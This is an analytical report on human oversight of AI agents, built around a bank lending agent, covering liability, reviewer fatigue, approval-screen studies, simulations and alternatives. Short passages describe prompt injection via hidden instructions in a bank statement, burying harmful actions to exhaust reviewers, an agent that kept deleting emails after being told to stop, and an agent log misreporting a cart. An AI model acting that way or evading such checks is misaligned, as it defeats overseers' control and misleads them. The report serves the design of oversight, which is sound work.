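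Hundreds of lawyers skipped a quick check despite a real chance of getting caught. Liability may still have some effect, since lawyers might check even less if they had nothing to fear. These figures don't measure that effect, because more lawyers use AI each year and nobody knows how many filings contain AI research.

One likely reason the lawyers did not check is that they did not suspect anything. Deterrence depends on how likely the signer *thinks* a fault is, and an invented citation looks just like a real one. Some of the lawyers had also used products sold for legal research, which they may have trusted more than a general chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. A lawyer who believed the rate was one in a thousand would see little reason to check.

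Courts also punish what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that he had cited invented cases, but he did not tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern. These penalties are useful because they encourage lawyers to admit errors, but only after the false citation is already before the court.

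Some courts now specify what filers must check. One state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. Vaquill reports that one federal appeals court required a sanctioned firm to certify its filings for two years, while another considered a certification rule for everyone and decided against it. A duty to verify citations repeats part of what Rule 11 already requires, but a lawyer who has to confirm that each case exists can hardly believe that proofreading the brief is enough.

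### Responsibility without control

In all these examples, the law at least targets someone who could have done better, but SmarterArticles quotes two warnings from 2019 about people who could not have.

Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term *quasi-automation* for a process that is effectively automated, with people added as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". The company benefits because rules on fully automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may not apply once a person is involved. It can also point to a named person when something goes wrong, even if a court later finds that the person had no real influence on the decision.

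In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A common example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame,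 since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which is difficult for almost anyone.

Judges can consider how much control a signer had when they set a penalty. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The decision seems fair to the local counsel, but it could encourage other lawyers to send briefs to local counsel too late to be read before filing.

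### Silva Urdaneta's test of material control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at the Universidad Central del Este, proposes a more systematic approach for civil claims based on fault. As Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) sets out, the test is whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and actually used it. That capacity has four conditions:

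- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

A payments clerk who sees only an amount and an account number fails the first condition if the loan was based on a forged payslip. An officer whose manager questions every departure from the agent's advice may fail the third. Logs can help prove who had control, but Silva Urdaneta treats them as evidence, not as a further condition.

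To establish liability, an injured person must show that oversight was poor and that this caused the loss. Causation is hard to prove when even a careful reviewer would have missed many errors. Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spain and France, points to the doctrine of loss of chance, which lets a court compensate someone for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. Suppose a bank wrongly terminates a loan, costing the borrower €10,000, and a proper review would have stopped 60 per cent of such errors. A court might award €6,000. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would then be useful evidence in court as well as in management reports.

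If the operator lacked control, the court has to find out who controlled the technical, organisational and decision-making conditions that mattered. At the bank, that might be the executive who allowed 72 seconds per file, or the supplier whose screen hid the source documents. Liability does not pass automatically to the company that deployed the system or the one that built it.

The approach has a drawback for borrowers, who rarely know how a bank organises its work and could spend years suing the wrong person. It is also open to abuse, because an officer who escapes liability by lacking information has no reason to ask for more, and a bank might prefer officers who do not ask. To prevent this, courts would have to hold the person who withheld the information responsible, as Silva Urdaneta's search for the actor in control allows.

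### Whom should the bank's signature bind?

For the lending agent, a personal certification looks most promising when the contract is signed (point 5), if it covers one specific fact. For example, a manager could certify that they compared the borrower's income with the original payslips. The comparison takes minutes, an auditor can repeat it later, and the manager can hold the contract back. Certifying that the loan is "sound" would be much less useful, because a borrower may default for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and the manager would be taking on a risk instead of doing a check.

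Changes to the agent's permissions (point 8) suit personal liability for similar reasons. They are rare, and the system can record who approved each one and what that person saw. A wrongful termination (point 7) is also likely to be discovered, because the borrower has good reason to complain.

Refusals (point 3) are harder, because wrongful ones rarely come to light and an officer runs almost no risk by refusing a sound loan. If the officer is personally liable for bad approvals, refusing is the safe choice when in doubt. Auditing has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is best. A legislator who makes officers liable for approvals (point 4) should therefore expect some good borrowers to be refused, and should at least require the bank to use planted files to test for wrongful refusals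 too.

The officer may also be the wrong person to punish. Someone with 400 approvals a day cannot comply by trying harder, and a larger fine will mostly make the job harder to fill. One alternative is to follow Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which makes top executives answer for a company's internal controls as well as its financial figures. A bank executive could certify each quarter how many files each reviewer handled, which documents they could open and what share of planted errors they stopped. The executive controls staffing, and a regulator could check the certificate against the bank's logs without proving what anyone knew about a particular loan.

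## What makes a required approval effective?

An executive who has to certify that the bank's reviewers can do their job needs to know whether six conditions hold. Reviewers need some information from a source other than the agent, enough time, knowledge of the task, and the power to refuse without penalty. They also need few enough requests to stay attentive, and each request has to cover enough of the work for them to judge it. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and most of it comes from outside banking.

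### Information from outside the agent

A reviewer who sees only the agent's account can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. In one of the user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant had an agent order a pizza. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Similarly, a loan officer who reads the agent's income figure without opening the payslip can't tell whether the figure is correct.

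An attacker can target the human reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a borrower could submit a bank statement with hidden instructions that lead the agent to write a reassuring summary.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much it can help to give people better evidence. Four groups of 20 volunteers judged the same kinds of request on different screens.

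| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

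The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Stating the combined effect also did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests on each screen.

In the proposed system, separate software records what the agent does, so the screen does not depend on the agent's description. Hossain and colleagues tested this software on 120 violations. It recognised 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It did worse when parts of the record were missing.

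Such a record would show that the bank's agent opened a payslip and entered €6,000, but not that the figure included a one-off bonus. The officer still needs the payslip to see that.

### Time and knowledge

The volunteers with the most evidence typically spent more than half a minute on short, scripted cases. An officer who has to open a payslip, a bank statement and a contract will need much longer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests a maximum workload for each shift in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It also suggests that reviewers do no other tasks during reviews and take breaks after demanding decisions. A workload limit is easier to enforce than a duty to allow "enough time", because an inspector can divide hours by approvals.

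Extra time helps little if the reviewer does not know what to look for. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people who feel less qualified than a system tend to defer to it. But expertise does not fully protect reviewers from a system's mistakes. In a study the report describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

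### The power to refuse

According to the EDPS report, reviewers may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. DLA Piper adds that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing more fully than agreeing. If an officer must write a paragraph to overrule the lending agent but can agree with a click, the bank encourages agreement. It could ask for an equally detailed reason for agreeing or disagreeing, although this would lengthen every review.

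The EDPS checklist recommends stating the power to override in the job description and letting reviewers halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The reviewer's pay matters too, because an officer who earns a bonus on each new loan has a reason to approve doubtful ones.

The software must also enforce the approver's refusal. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction to the model is a weak safeguard, so the bank's payment system should reject any large payout that lacks a recorded approval, whatever the agent does.

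### What long use of agents does to reviewers

A qualified reviewer may lose some of the skills the job needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. A credit officer who has spent two years confirming an agent's income figures may rarely have calculated an income from payslips in that time.

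The paper reviews research linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. For example, developers who supervise coding agents can become so distant from the code that they struggle to fix simple problems. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers reward confident, easy-to-skim summaries with approval, and agents trained on those approvals produce more of them.

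This position paper relies on other people's research, some of it preliminary or based on self-reports, and it does not establish how quickly a loan officer's skills would decline. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but it does not prove that people cannot learn to supervise them.

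Proposed remedies for developers include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Developers can also prompt reviewers to say what evidence would change their minds, and use software to check anything that requires no judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, stop setting targets for the number of approvals, and require people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Users may dislike some of these measures, because the ones that reduce over-reliance also slow them down.

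The bank could withhold the agent's recommendation on one in every 20 files each officer reviews. That would keep officers in practice and show how well each decides alone.

### How much should one request cover?

An approval request can cover too small a step for a person to judge. For example, a loan officer who is asked to let an agent open one file learns almost nothing about whether the loan is sound. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands.

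A single check at the end of a long task can come too late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, since frequent checks interrupt the user and infrequent ones let an early mistake spoil later steps. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. A mistake found early does less damage, although saving time is not the same as catching more errors.

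Approving a plan in advance has a different weakness, which is that the agent can depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The bank therefore also needs a check just before money moves or a refusal goes out.

In lending, each approval should cover one application and include its documents. A reviewer who gets 50 refusals at once may sign them in bulk, as Cigna's doctors did. The request should also compare the result with the bank's requirements. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing an agent's work, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Only 12 people took part, and a later display based on the requirements list did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

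### A reviewer's day in numbers

Suppose an agent proposes 720 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and one reviewer has 360 minutes to check them. Reviewing every action leaves 30 seconds for each. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 17 per cent of the harmful actions among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did.

If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the day, about 0.69 of them fall among the first 50 and the other 9.31 come later. The reviewer can expect to stop

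0.69 × 0.17 + 9.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6

Now suppose a software filter forwards only 36 actions, 9 of them harmful. The reviewer has 10 minutes for each.

| Arrangement | Time per action | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 720 | 30 seconds | 17%, then 5% | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Review the 36 forwarded | 10 minutes | 17% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Review the 36 forwarded, with better checking | 10 minutes | 60% | 5.4 | 4.6 |

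The filter alone adds about one stopped action a day. Most of the gain comes from assuming that the catch rate rises to 60 per cent. A shorter queue makes careful checking possible but does not guarantee it. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed requests after a model had screened them did not stop a larger share of the bad ones than people who reviewed every request.

The reviewer can't stop harmful actions that the filter misses. In this example, one a day goes through unseen. If the filter missed five of the ten, a reviewer with a 60 per cent catch rate would stop only three. If the reviewer's catch rate were 17 per cent, the filter would have to forward at least four of the ten to do better than reviewing everything.

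The number of errors can also hide how much they cost. Suppose the action that the filter misses is a €200,000 payout to a fraudster, while the other nine would cost €500 each. Even a perfect reviewer who sees only the forwarded actions could save only €4,500. The exhausted reviewer who checks all 720 has about a 6 per cent chance of stopping the payout, which is worth nearly €12,000 on average. The bank should therefore forward every large payout, even if the filter rates it as safe.

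The bank also needs to look for harmful actions the filter missed among the 684 it does not forward. Checking ten of them a day at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, and the sample would include the harmful one only about once every 68 working days.

Filtering also has legal consequences. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, the UK regulator's draft guidance requires meaningful human involvement in each decision about a person, while the reviewer can still change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough. A UK bank that filtered refusals this way could not describe the unreviewed refusals as human decisions, so it would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

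### When more requests make review worse

Sending more actions to a human reviewer can let more harmful ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. An AI model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action at or above a chosen threshold goes to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

The data are 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan selected to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent:

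catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the threshold for requiring approval is too high, dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but if it is too low, the reviewer sees so many actions that they become too tired to notice the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit that fatigue by burying a harmful action among routine ones. In a simulation where the reviewer had a capacity of 25, a system that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that sent 26 per cent resisted the attack until about 100 routine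 actions had occurred.

Turan states that the study involved no real reviewers and that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The simulated reviewer is also perfect at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The percentages in the table therefore do not predict what would happen at a bank.

The result also depends on the order of the queue. In the model, a review reduces attention only for the actions that come after it. If the riskiest requests came first, adding routine ones at the end would take more time but could not increase the number of dangerous actions approved. A bank can sort loan applications this way because the applications can wait a few hours, but it cannot sort requests from an agent that needs an answer before its next step.

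The number of approval requests affects safety as well as convenience. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has told US standards officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, so a regulator should ask for evidence that its filters select the right actions.

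### How a regulator could test the review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent at a financial institution. It would state what the agent may do, how independently it acts and the evidence for those claims. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.

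The proposal, a working draft, has five levels of autonomy. At level T2, a person approves every material action. For example, a loan agent checks an applicant's credit and income but pauses for approval each time before it writes to the bank's systems. If the logs consistently show people approving by reflex, the agent counts as T3, the level for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when needed. The bank would then no longer get credit for the approvals as a human control. Colorado's rules similarly require evidence of a real review before a company can rely on it.

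Planting errors in the cases an officer reviews is the most direct way to measure what share of errors the officer catches. The software has to block the proposed action in these test cases whatever the officer answers, so that nobody receives a refusal letter or a payment because of the test.

A bank that tests itself can inflate its result by planting obvious faults, and officers can warn each other about them, so an outside assessor should choose the faults and keep the timing secret.

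Small tests are also imprecise. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent. If the officer catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. But adding 200 faulty files to 1,000 loans that include 40 bad ones raises the share of bad files from 4 to 20 per cent, and an officer who keeps finding faults may look harder. Combining results from many officers gives a large sample without planting so many errors in each officer's files, but it provides less information about any one officer. The extra alertness can also be useful in itself, and the EDPS checklist lists planted errors as a way to maintain attention.

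Time per approval is easy to collect, and very short times are strong evidence that nobody read the file. Long times are weaker evidence of care, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead, because an officer who averages three minutes over 100 files may have spent half an hour on each of eight and 39 seconds on each of the rest. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose looking at the whole distribution of times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work.

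Edit and refusal rates are harder to interpret. DLA Piper notes that very few overrides may mean the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. A high rate may result from a poor system, a confusing screen or inadequate training. Officers can also raise both rates without checking anything, by correcting punctuation in the agent's summaries and refusing a few sound loans. A falling refusal rate is most worrying when the catch rate on planted errors is also falling.

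In a sampled quality check, a second officer decides a random selection of files again. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example and recommends including different outcomes, so the bank's sample should contain both approvals and refusals. The second officer should work from the original documents without seeing the agent's advice or the earlier decision, because two people who rely on the same summary are likely to miss the same errors.

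Even then, a disagreement does not show who was right. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Real officers may differ less, but the bank needs written lending standards before it can treat the second answer as correct.

All these measures can become less reliable once people aim for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, they are also a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use them to punish staff. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and acknowledge that nobody has yet established which thresholds separate careful approval from reflexive approval. They also leave open whether catching planted errors predicts how people handle unusual cases in real work.

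The bank's response to a missed error affects the quality of later data. If it disciplines the officer, colleagues have more reason to warn each other about tests and to refuse sound loans to be safe. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining instead. If most officers miss the same planted error, the bank should look for the cause in the screen, the workload or the training before it blames the officers.

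## Why require a person where an automated check catches more errors?

A bank that tests its reviewers may find that software catches more errors than they do. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent. Whether the law should still require a person after such a result depends on what the person is there to do.

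### What a person could be there for

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision. Five matter most here: catching errors, taking responsibility, treating the affected person with respect, making the decision legitimate, and slowing the process down. The other four are taking over in an emergency, serving as proof that somebody acted on the risk, keeping a job, and helping people use the system.

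According to Crootof and colleagues, lawmakers rarely state which role they want the person to play, although each role requires something different. For example, correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining a decision requires only understanding it.

People do sometimes seem to catch many errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, MIDAS, that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. To achieve that reduction on the same mix of cases while keeping every sound accusation, reviewers would have had to drop about 94 per cent of the wrong ones. That is implausibly high, so they probably reviewed a different mix of cases.

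This first reason can hold even if software catches more errors, because a bank can use both software and a person. Its strength depends on how many errors the person stops that the software misses, and how many sound decisions the person spoils. In Anthropic's study, people added 6 catches out of 1,053, which nearly defeats this reason in the case of plainly dangerous commands. A person adds more when they have information the software lacks. For example, a system may calculate the risk of an operation by assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, while the doctor knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

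The other reasons for requiring a person still hold when reviewers catch few errors, but different evidence can defeat them. Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if the reviewer had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Steering control was at the wrong station, and the on-screen notice was too small for either helmsman to realise it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, although he later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system faced any known consequences. Evidence that a reviewer could not have changed the outcome defeats the case for blaming that reviewer. Blaming them anyway makes them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

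The argument from respect for the affected person is harder to test. In its strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, however accurate the machine is. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this view as "neo-Luddite", but the disagreement is philosophical, and error rates can't settle it.

A weaker version is that somebody should listen to the person, consider their circumstances and answer their objections. Evidence can show that a procedure fails to do this. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, so they cannot have considered anyone's circumstances. Evidence would also weaken the argument itself if it showed that refused applicants felt better treated by a fast automated decision with a clear explanation and a way to object. Neither version is a strong reason to require a person when an agent pays a supplier's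 invoice.

Legitimacy matters most when the state decides, because a defendant or benefit claimant cannot choose a different decision-maker. Crootof and colleagues note that France bans automated decision-making in its courts. They also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though whether the data came from a third party mattered far more. Such surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which a nominal reviewer might increase without improving the decision. Legitimacy does not justify requiring an official who can neither explain the result nor exercise any discretion, for example because a statute sets the benefit amount by formula.

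The last reason to require a person is that people slow a process down. Crootof and colleagues imagine a rule requiring a person to approve every trade on the stock market, which would remove most of the advantage of high-frequency trading. But a timer can also slow a process down. This reason therefore fails if there is evidence that a timer works equally well, or if logs show that reviewers click within a second.

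Professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. Protecting jobs can be a legitimate aim, but Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state that aim openly, so that the public can weigh it against any harm from worse decisions.

### Green's case against mandates

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

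People follow bad advice from software and reject good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations from the software can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

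Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use such a system.

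Green would make the institution justify the system before using it. The institution would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Untrustworthy algorithm | Trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs little discretion | Mostly or only people | Mostly or only software |
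| Decision needs much discretion | Only people | Mostly or only people |

Where the table allows "mostly" people, the agency may add software only if rigorous research shows that it helps. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

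Green's proposal therefore gives people sole charge of some decisions and might remove them from others, where their involvement could make the decisions worse.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that people can oversee software under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four. Overseers must be able to change the outcome (causal power), understand the situation (epistemic access), be able to act on their own judgement (self-control) and want to prevent harm (fitting intentions).

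Some evidence supports this reply. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's advice can help. A better approval screen also helped people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Green accepts that oversight can improve but doubts that it can improve enough, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. That argument is stronger for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, than for facts. An officer who is worse than an agent at predicting defaults may still see from a payslip that part of the income was a one-off bonus.

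Agents also make it harder to rely on approval before use. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing long tasks thoroughly costs too much for most companies. They conclude that people must supervise agents as they work. Their argument shows why testing in advance is not enough, but it does not show that people can catch what testing misses. An automated monitor could also do the supervising.

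Green's final step fits government better than business, because voters do not choose a bank's directors. A banking supervisor could review the bank's evidence instead, but applicants would then have less say than residents have in Cambridge. Green's objection about legitimising bad systems is also weaker where a company may use the system anyway. If removing the duty to review refusals would leave the agent running without any review, it could be better to keep the duty, even though it is a weak safeguard.

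### What the alternatives can and cannot do

| Safeguard | What it does best | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Catch errors at high volume | Take responsibility or give the affected person a human hearing |
| Limits set in advance | Cap the damage from an error | Judge a case that falls within the limits |
| Signed spending mandate | Prove what the customer authorised | Show that a payment within its terms is sensible |
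| Delay before an action takes effect | Slow the process and leave time for a check | Catch an error if nobody looks |
| Right to reversal | Undo an error | Recover money that has gone or repair other lasting harm |
| Strict liability for the company | Make the company answer for harm | Give the person a hearing, or reach harm that nobody reports |
| Review on request | Give the person a hearing and reasons | Find errors that nobody contests |
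| Ban on the automated use | Keep a decision with people for reasons of respect or legitimacy | Prevent human error |

Some people who trust automated checks still keep some approvals for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's automated check. A manager at one of them, Garner Health, does not let it approve messages to other people because he dislikes having Claude act on his behalf with another person. An engineer at another, Gusto, checks each action himself when he works on live systems, partly because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so they may not be typical, but their reasons concern more than how many errors the check catches.

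Limits work best in combination. If the bank caps each automatic loan at €100,000 but sets no daily total, the agent can make 50 bad loans of €99,000 in a day and lose nearly €5 million. A daily cap of €1 million would stop it after ten loans.

A signed spending mandate attaches such limits to a customer's instruction. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a customer can either sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, or sign the final basket. The cryptographic signature lets others verify what the customer authorised. The bank could use a similar mandate to restrict a payout to one account and one amount. But if the agent approved the loan because it misread a payslip, the payment would still comply with the mandate.

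Delaying or reversing a decision works well when someone can restore the earlier position. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades. Markets now have what Crootof and colleagues call "tripwires", which halt trading when algorithms behave unusually. In Britain, banks can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. Similar measures would help less after a loan refusal, because the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy by the time the bank reopens her application.

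Strict liability means the company pays for harm even if nobody was careless. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that existing rules, including contract terms that limit liability, distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm they cause. It proposes shifting liability away from the humans in the loop.

This would give companies a reason to improve the whole system, but only if people claim compensation. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly terminates five loans a year, costing each borrower €10,000, and a check that prevents all five costs €20,000. If every borrower claims, the check saves the bank €30,000. If only one in five claims, the bank expects to pay €10,000 in compensation, so it saves €10,000 by skipping the check. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, extends liability without fault to software.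 It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help these borrowers.

Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose bringing in human experts only when someone appeals against an algorithm's decision. This lets the experts spend their time on disputed cases and gives those who appeal a hearing. But, like any review on request, it misses wrongful refusals that nobody contests.

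A ban makes sense when the objection is to the use itself. Green's examples are predictive policing and police facial recognition, where greater accuracy would not answer critics who object to the surveillance. For other uses, a ban could leave people worse off if human decision-makers are more biased or less accurate than the automated system. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has suggested prohibiting human involvement in some circumstances, where it would add error and bias.

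### What political and company leaders meant by human control

In November 2026 several leaders called for humans to stay in control of AI, but they were mostly talking about larger questions than loan approvals. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was warning about advanced AI that could build its own successors without human direction. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his warning that AI development could outpace human control.

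Burnham wants international agreement on four "guardrails" and plans to pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. In a business, that would mean supervising AI rather than approving each action in advance. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. In the statement, he does not propose reserving any business decision for a person. Since February, UK law has allowed companies to automate most significant decisions, with safeguards.

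The dispute among AI companies was about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

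Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but described his view on letting AI complete specific tasks as "mixed". His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he considers more autonomy for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this kind. He would also accept limits on AI that develops more powerful AI, and on uses that threaten jobs.

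He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies, and reports that Axios stands by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. According to Mills, he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

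Amodei's distinction helps separate the accuracy of a decision from its legitimacy, but it does not settle who should decide a loan or a benefit claim. A bank's agent completes a task when it refuses a loan. A welfare agency could say that its software also completes a task when it stops someone's benefits, but the software would also be exercising state power over that person.

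## Which decision points should require a person?

The reasons for requiring a person apply to only some of the lending agent's eight decision points, so a legislator has to choose among them. In 2026, several governments and companies proposed ways to choose. Most of these proposals are based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

### Where existing proposals place approvals

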